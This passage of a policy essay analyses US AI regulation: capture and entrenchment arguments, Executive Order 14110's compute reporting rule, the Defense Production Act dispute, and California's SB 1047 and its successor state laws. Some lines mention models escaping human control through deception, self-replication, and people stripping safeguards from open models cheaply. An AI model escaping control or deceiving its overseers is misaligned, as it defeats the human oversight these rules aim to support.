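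Legislators also reduced SB 53's requirements before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped smaller companies, and dropping the audits helped the largest ones too. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance work would have opposed both changes.

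Accusations of regulatory capture may have influenced which regulations companies were willing to support. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", and he praised SB 53 for distinguishing between large and small companies.

The companies may still be guilty of exploitation, because Marcus had warned of two kinds of capture, and the second is a rule too weak to do much. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger regulation, judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law. If Mowshowitz is right, a company could gain from such a bill without excluding any competitors. This is some evidence for the exploitation charge, but it suggests that companies use their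 influence more to get lighter rules for themselves than to get heavier ones for others. The charge has not been fully tested, however, because Congress has never enacted an AI license that companies could exploit.

### Whether the rules would entrench the leaders anyway

The strongest evidence for the entrenchment charge comes from other industries. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15 percent and that concentration among the vendors rose by about 17 percent. Lawmakers had not written the law to help Google, but websites that dropped vendors tended to keep the big ones.

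McCune's own example is less convincing. He writes that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, while the biggest institutions grew. But the number of federally insured banks and thrifts had already fallen from about 17,900 in 1984 to about 7,700 in 2010, before the law could have had any effect. The number of new banks is a better measure of barriers to entry, and it did collapse after 2010. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated, however, that at least three-quarters of the collapse would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

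Airlines show that the kind of license matters. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly which routes, and between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic service and approved none, a clear case of entrenchment. Congress abolished these economic controls in 1978, and Yandle mentions airline executives who later missed the regulated prices. The government had also licensed airlines for safety, and it continued to do so as dozens of new airlines started up. The board had considered whether the public needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it did not, whereas a safety regulator considers whether the aircraft and crews are fit to fly. An AI license that depended on published tests would be closer to the safety kind, although an agency with wide discretion could drift toward the economic kind.

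Kahn responds to Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is too favorable to regulation, because restaurants are cheaper to open than AI companies and less likely to lose their market by opening six months late.

The burden of complying with AI regulation depends on a company's size. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI. For a company with €5 million in annual revenue, the upper figure is 6.6 percent of revenue. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so even ten times the upper estimate would add only about 4 percent to the cost of a frontier model like it.

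Revenue and compute thresholds therefore remove most of the problem for small companies. SB 53 still places a few lighter duties on smaller developers whose models exceed its compute threshold, so Amodei's description of it as a law for the very largest companies is slightly too generous. His point about customers also proves less than he suggests, because most start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are not trying to replace them. The company that might replace them is a well-funded laboratory, which will cross any sensible threshold just as it becomes a serious rival. It can pay for compliance and would have more to fear from a slow or hostile licensing office.

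Thresholds also do little to protect open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it could not comply with a license that required it to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, however rich it was. The entrenchment charge is therefore strong against licenses with such duties, but weak against disclosure rules with a high threshold. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but whether such rules would leave any room depends on their details.

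### The opponents' own interests

The people who allege regulatory capture also have money at stake. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing its Llama models openly. Sacks and Andreessen are investors, and many of the start-ups that Andreessen's firm backs build on free open models. When the firm introduced the podcast *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) in August 2025, it promised to explain why open-source AI is "not just ideology, but business strategy".

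Yandle's theory also applies to opponents of regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, extends it to deregulation and finds the same alliance between people who act on principle and people who stand to profit. In AI policy, the Baptists of deregulation are people like Thierer, who defended permissionless innovation years before ChatGPT, and the bootleggers are investors whose companies would have to pay for compliance. McCune warns that the financial backers of safety groups often have "a vested interest" in slowing competitors, but his own employer has an interest in the opposite result.

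## The 2023 executive order and the fight over compute reporting

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which for the first time required American companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful AI models. The requirement was much weaker than the licensing that Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in May. A company whose model exceeded a set compute threshold had to tell the government about it, but could still train and release it as planned. Advocates of light-touch regulation attacked the requirement anyway, and President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

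In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Chilson (2024) of the Abundance Institute counted 136 tasks for federal agencies in the order and found only two longer executive orders in American history. Most of the tasks called for reports, guidance and plans. Section 4.2 contained the compute reporting requirement.

### What section 4.2 required

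The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

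Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order relied on training computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes and proteins.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster qualified if its machines sat in one data center, were on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 16-bit precision. The two thresholds fit together:

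10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, so a qualifying cluster could produce a reportable model in about a month.

Model developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm, and what they had done to fix any problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

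Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Congress in March 2024 that developers would have to submit to "government run 'red teaming'". Section 4.2 of the order required companies to hand over test results, but it did not put officials in charge of the tests or give them the model. The section was less clear about whether a company that had run no tests would have to start.

Another part of section 4.2, which relied on a different emergency law, told Commerce to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, supported the aim of stopping foreign cyber threats but warned that the reporting could be burdensome and could slow AI development.

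### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a one-time mandatory survey of AI companies on January 26, 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would e-mail BIS if it planned to start a training run or acquire a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days, with seven days for any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop e-mailing BIS.

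| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | One data center, network over 100 gigabits per second, 10^20 operations per second | Any linked machines, network over 300 gigabits per second, more than 10^20 operations per second |
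| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | By the 15th of January, April, July and October |

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had told the Washington Post in November 2023 that reporting to the government would probably make AI harder and more expensive to develop. The added expense would have been tiny for companies that could afford to train models above the thresholds.

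Small companies had more reason to worry about the order's biological threshold. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale published ESM3, a protein model that took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold.

BIS also assumed in its estimate that its questions would stay modest. Charlie Bullock defended the rule in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, but pointed out that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the topics on its list. He also noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for not complying.

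The companies most likely to file reports raised fairly mild objections. Anthropic asked to report twice a year rather than quarterly and to have more time to answer questions, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. According to Bullock, no leading AI lab objected to mandatory reporting as such. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, accepted that Commerce had a role but was concerned about the quarterly schedule. The demand to withdraw the rule came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group that would never have had to file a report. The labs' mild response is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because the rule applied only to companies of their own size and would not have burdened smaller rivals.

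### The Defense Production Act dispute

The order took its authority from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents mostly use the act to make manufacturers fill government contracts first or to pay for new production capacity. The order did not cite the provision of the act that authorized section 4.2. BIS later relied on section 705, which lets the president demand reports and records that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

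On the day Biden signed the order, the R Street Institute argued in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that it stretched the broad terms of the Defense Production Act. In November 2023, Americans for Prosperity asked the administration for records on its use of the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in January 2024 that there was no national emergency on AI, according to a Politico report carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In February, twenty state attorneys general told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that the act allowed the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology.

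Chilson made the fullest case against this use of the Defense Production Act at a House hearing on March 21, 2024. He argued that the act exists to increase defense production, whereas section 4.2 would produce only "reams of filings" and might discourage companies from building large models. He said the Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. He also argued that the act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since AI had been developing for decades and the United States was ahead.

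The argument about emergencies is the easiest to answer, because section 705 does not require an emergency. Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. He also quotes the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial but thought the section was "clearly written" and granted strong authority.

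Chilson's point about production is better. Section 705 covers information needed to administer a law about industrial capacity, and whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen seems a different subject. BIS replied that the defense industry would build these models into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and secure. It also said the industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models to develop weapons. A judge could have accepted this reasoning or seen it as an excuse for safety regulation. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which slightly weakened the grounds for Bullock's confidence in the rule. No company sued, so no court decided whether Section 705 authorized it.

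Not all supporters thought the act was the ideal basis. Bullock would have preferred a law from Congress, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness who defended the order at the hearing, said the White House had used the act because Congress had failed to legislate. In his opening statement in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Adam Thierer also called on Congress to act, but he wanted it to build on agencies' existing powers in each sector, override state AI laws and give developers a "green light". He did not propose a reporting duty, so the choice of statute was not his only objection.

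Critics continued to make legal arguments against the order until its last weeks. In January 2025 the Mercatus Center published a paper by Ashley Mehra arguing that section 4.2 went beyond the act's scope and history.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) in February that the compute threshold was too hard to enforce. That seems doubtful. A developer has to plan a large training run in detail to pay for it, and BIS specified how to count operations, with a multiplication followed by an addition counting as two. A company could have lied, but BIS would have known where the large clusters were and could have asked how they were being used.

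A more serious complaint was that the threshold would catch the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, raised it in October 2024 in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024). ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) cited a paper on the limits of compute thresholds by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, who argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

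Two models released in late 2024 supported her argument. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the standard approximation took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the order's threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta had used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 beat that model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. OpenAI's o1, released in September, got better answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question, and a threshold on training doesn't count that computation.

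How much a poor proxy matters depends on what the rule requires of models above the threshold. If the rule bans them, it can keep a harmless product off the market. Under section 4.2, the developer of a harmless model would only have had to file reports. Dangerous models below the threshold were the larger problem, but they were a reason to add capability tests or lower the threshold, and light-touch advocates asked for neither. R Street wanted policy to focus on what systems do in use rather than on their inputs or design. That approach avoids the proxy, but officials would learn little about a model's dangers until somebody used it.

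### Trade secrets

Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, asked whether Commerce could keep AI companies' secrets from China when hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's e-mail the year before. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes. Mace also cited John Villasenor of Brookings, who had warned that the reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign spies and saboteurs.

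Mace exaggerated what companies had to provide. She spoke of "crown jewel secrets" shared "on a daily basis", but the order did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves, and BIS later proposed quarterly reports. Still, a government file listing the location of every large cluster and the defenses around every frontier model would be valuable to a thief. BIS promised to treat the information as confidential under the act, which forbids publishing it unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, but legal confidentiality does not prevent hacking.

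The objection about data security was the easiest to address without dropping the reporting requirement. Anthropic asked for secure handling of its answers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted companies' answers stored safely and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already invited suggestions on how to store the data.

### Reporting, licensing and open models

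Many critics treated the reporting duty as a step toward broader regulation. NetChoice vice president Carl Szabo called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* and said existing rules already governed AI. R Street feared that developers would eventually need layers of "bureaucratic permission slips" before launching anything. Huddleston told the hearing that innovators would have to seek the government's permission.

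Section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse permission. Bullock stressed this too, writing that the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. But in the same essay he called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" and said that most of the more ambitious schemes would need the same information. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* welcomed the rule but warned that reporting would not guarantee responsible behavior. The critics were right that some supporters wanted to go further. Yet reports showing no dangerous abilities would have weakened the case for licensing, so critics who said the risk was speculative had reason to want that evidence.

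Investors worried most about open models. Andreessen Horowitz organized a letter to Biden, which Chilson dates to November 2, 2023. The signatories, who included Tobi Lütke of Shopify, Amjad Masad of Replit and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, said the order threatened open-source software's role as a counterweight to proprietary platforms. A month later Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told a Senate forum that "prohibiting or inhibiting" open-source AI would reduce security, entrench large companies and shut out academics. He supported this partly with the false claim that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions.

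The order did not prohibit open models. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called it good news for openness "on paper" but warned that much depended on the details. The requirement to report who possessed a model's weights fit open models badly, because a developer could not know this after publishing them. Horowitz was more concerned about a study of open models that the order commissioned, which he and others feared would lead to restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study in July 2024. It called for more government research and expertise but did not recommend restricting open weights at that time.

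### Repeal and what survived

By the summer of 2024, the order had become a partisan issue. At a July hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that Biden's executive actions on AI punished American innovation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*). At a committee session later that month, he proposed rescinding the order (FedScoop, *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*). In September, he wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to ask about its part in drafting the order (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024).

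In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform mentioned neither the Defense Production Act nor compute. The complaint about ideas was probably aimed at other parts of the order, such as those on discrimination. After the election, Casado told Fortune (2024) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy, though Elon Musk, then close to Trump, had supported California's SB 1047.

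Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, undo whatever hindered American dominance in AI, and produce an action plan within 180 days. The new order contained no reporting requirement, and Commerce never finished its rule.

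The government could no longer require companies to tell it about their models under section 4.2, but much of the testing work survived because it did not depend on that section. Commerce had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. Those agreements were voluntary, so revoking Biden's order did not cancel them, and the institute continued under a new name, CAISI, from June 2025. The order had also told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological dangers in AI. The department's nuclear security agency kept working with Anthropic, and in August 2025 the company announced a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that they had developed together.

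### Whether the objection was to the threshold or the president

After the order ended, legislators in California and New York put its 10^26 compute threshold into their laws on frontier models, and the threshold appeared again in federal drafts in 2026. Anyone who had objected only to Biden's use of an old statute should have been able to accept the same threshold from a legislature.

In an August 2024 letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the threshold in SB 1047 arbitrary, even though state legislators, not a president, had proposed it. The bill would have required much more than reports, so the letter doesn't show that the firm would have fought a law limited to reporting. By December 2025, the firm was inviting Congress to consider mandatory disclosure for the more powerful base models.

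Cato's concern about executive power was evidently sincere. In 2026 the Pentagon, under a Republican president, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. In a Cato Institute post, Huddleston called the threat executive overreach, much as she had said of Biden's order. But in 2024 she had also opposed the move toward a "permissioned" approach, and a reporting law from Congress would not have resolved that objection.

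The evidence on other groups is harder to interpret. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of frontier models, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praised the order for rejecting licensing but was wary of a growing government role. NetChoice, which had attacked Biden's motives in 2023, praised Trump's instincts and worried that a future president might misuse the order. That gentler response could reflect loyalty to Trump, or the fact that his order made testing voluntary while Biden's required reporting.

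## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Biden's order required companies to report on their largest models. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would also have made companies take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The bill used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

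### What the final bill required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text. A "covered model" had to meet two conditions: its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In 2024 these came to roughly the same thing. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If renting one costs $2 an hour, then:

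10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million

The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Developers' duties under the bill concerned four kinds of "critical harms". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The third was the same level of harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other harm of similar severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

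Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep the test results. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. No official had to approve the release, so this was not licensing, but a developer that misjudged the risk could be taken to court.

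From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, and notify the attorney general of safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from retaliating against employees who reported dangers to the state, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover.

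The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

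### What the August amendments removed

The bill had been stricter until August 15. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its sponsors, listed the changes in an overview, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed:

- the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency whose main tasks went to an existing one under a nine-member board
- the penalty of perjury for false certifications of compliance
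- civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk
- the standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety, which became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law
- explicit mention of shutdown and deletion of a model as court remedies
- a duty on developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices
- a duty to specify detailed tests before training began

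Amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Most of the opponents' best-known letters predate these changes, so a complaint that was fair in June could be out of date by September.

### The opponents and what they offered

Y Combinator organized a letter in June that about 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned through podcasts, a website and its August letter to Wiener. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

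Staff from several think tanks signed a joint letter in June, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published. The signers included Adam Thierer of R Street, Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, and staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Center for Data Innovation. They said the bill would write the precautionary principle into law by making developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance", and its text specified that this did not mean certainty.

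Some academics also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) named Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li among the critics. The opposition was not mainly Republican. Democratic Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren also opposed the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might not release models in California, much as Meta had withheld some from Europe.

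OpenAI objected to SB 1047 because it was a state law. On August 21, 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that CBRN risks were "best managed by the federal government" (OpenAI, 2024). Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Kwon supported a federal bill to give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. This division of labor was reasonable, since a state attorney general has no access to classified knowledge about weapons. But Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, so Kwon's alternative was then mostly voluntary.

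The investors who opposed SB 1047 offered less detail about how they would change it. On July 1, Wiener (2024) complained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had sent him a detailed proposal. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz replied that any regulation should minimize "the risk of negative outcomes" rather than restrict innovation, but it suggested no substitute text. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that the large companies said little about whistleblower protection in their long letters to lawmakers.

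### Jail, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false even before the amendments. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California requires stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest but mistaken forecast would not qualify. In its letter, a16z made the better argument that company officers would have had to swear to the size of risks nobody can measure, and that their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates nearly useless. The amendments removed the perjury clause more than six weeks before the veto.

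a16z's claim that even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above $100 million was mostly wrong. It cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but companies don't usually spend all their money on training one model. But Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, conceded in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the very largest start-ups could reach the threshold.

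The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost at the time. But 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million at the prices above, so a small company could hardly have reached that threshold by accident.

Opponents also contradicted each other about falling prices. Citing Moore's law, a16z predicted that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. The think tanks complained that a competitor could train the same model for less six months later and escape regulation. The think tanks had read the bill correctly, because it covered only models that met both conditions. At $1 per chip-hour, the training run above would cost $69 million and fall outside the bill.

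Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off copies that other people hold. Wiener had tried to fix this problem in June, but Brookings found that his wording was still ambiguous. The final text limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer", so it did not ban open models. The bill would also have covered none of the leading open models at the time, since even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was well below the threshold.

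The bill could still have restricted future open models. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer who knew this and published a model with dangerous abilities might have failed the duty of reasonable care. The think tanks called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They overstated its effect on models that proved harmless in tests, but they were right that it would have restricted dangerous ones.

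Wiener also described the bill inaccurately. On July 1 he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to test or reduce risks. But the bill then allowed large penalties even if no harm had occurred, which was why Anthropic asked him to change it. He also said the bill applied to companies doing business in California, but a16z pointed out that the text contained no such condition. The final definition of "developer" doesn't contain one either.

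### The supporters' case and Anthropic's two letters

Bengio, Hinton and Russell, with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that the bill left companies to assess their own risks and would not automatically make them liable for a catastrophe if they had taken reasonable care. Large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures, but could abandon those promises under commercial pressure.

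They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. I find this unconvincing, because audits and protocols cost money whether or not the danger exists. Their point about voluntary promises is stronger, and it also suggests that the extra cost would have been modest for companies that were keeping such promises.

Anthropic took a position between the two sides and then moved toward the supporters. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators adopted all its amendments. It wanted companies to publish safety plans and the state to enforce honesty about those plans without dictating their contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued against dictating the contents on the grounds that best practices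 did not exist yet and that its own staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied their safety policy to a product.

Legislators accepted many of these changes but kept the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. On August 21, the same day OpenAI declared its opposition, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred. Calvin answered that existing California law reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury. Amodei also doubted that Congress would act in time, although he agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter.

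### "Regulate uses, not models"

Many of the opponents agreed that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how models are made. In April 2024, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest with "those who abuse these tools".

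The principle works well for ordinary harms. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but a bank regulator already knows what unfair lending looks like and can use the first cases to learn how to prevent later ones.

It works badly if a single misuse could kill thousands of people, because there may be no second case in which to apply the lesson. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes one defender of the bill as saying of terrorists that making an attack illegal "is not going to stop them from doing it". For an open model, the developer's last good chance to prevent the harm is before publication.

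In its letter, a16z repeated Andreessen's point that building a bioweapon is already a crime. But the United States also requires laboratories to register with the government before they may hold anthrax or the Ebola virus. A critic of SB 1047 could answer that language models, unlike anthrax, have millions of innocent uses. That is a strong argument against treating models like pathogens and for limiting any duties to a few very dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties.

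Anthropic addressed the analogy to ordinary tools in July, writing that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's attack because the maker has no realistic way to prevent one. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. This works better for models that a company runs on its own machines, because users of open models can remove the training. The developer of an open model can still test it before choosing whether to publish it.

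### Newsom's veto

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. This objection gave little support to advocates of light regulation, since the obvious remedy would be to regulate more models.

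Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is close to "regulate uses, not models" and has the same weakness, because someone planning a biological attack could ask an ordinary chatbot for help outside any high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

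The opponents had won, but the governor had not adopted their view of the risk. In December, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's office said his next bill, SB 53, turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

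SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the plan. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to an earlier Assembly analysis.

Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it overlooked small, specialized models, but this concern had little influence on SB 53, which he later signed. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold and applies its main duties only to large companies, so it leaves those models out too. The larger change was that SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish how they handle the risk and follow what they publish.

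New York's legislature passed a bill closer to SB 1047 in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also forbade developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

Illinois then required the audits that California had dropped, in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar apart from the audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 but doesn't require safety frameworks or audits from large developers until 2028.

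| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published; developer chooses the contents | Much the same | Much the same |
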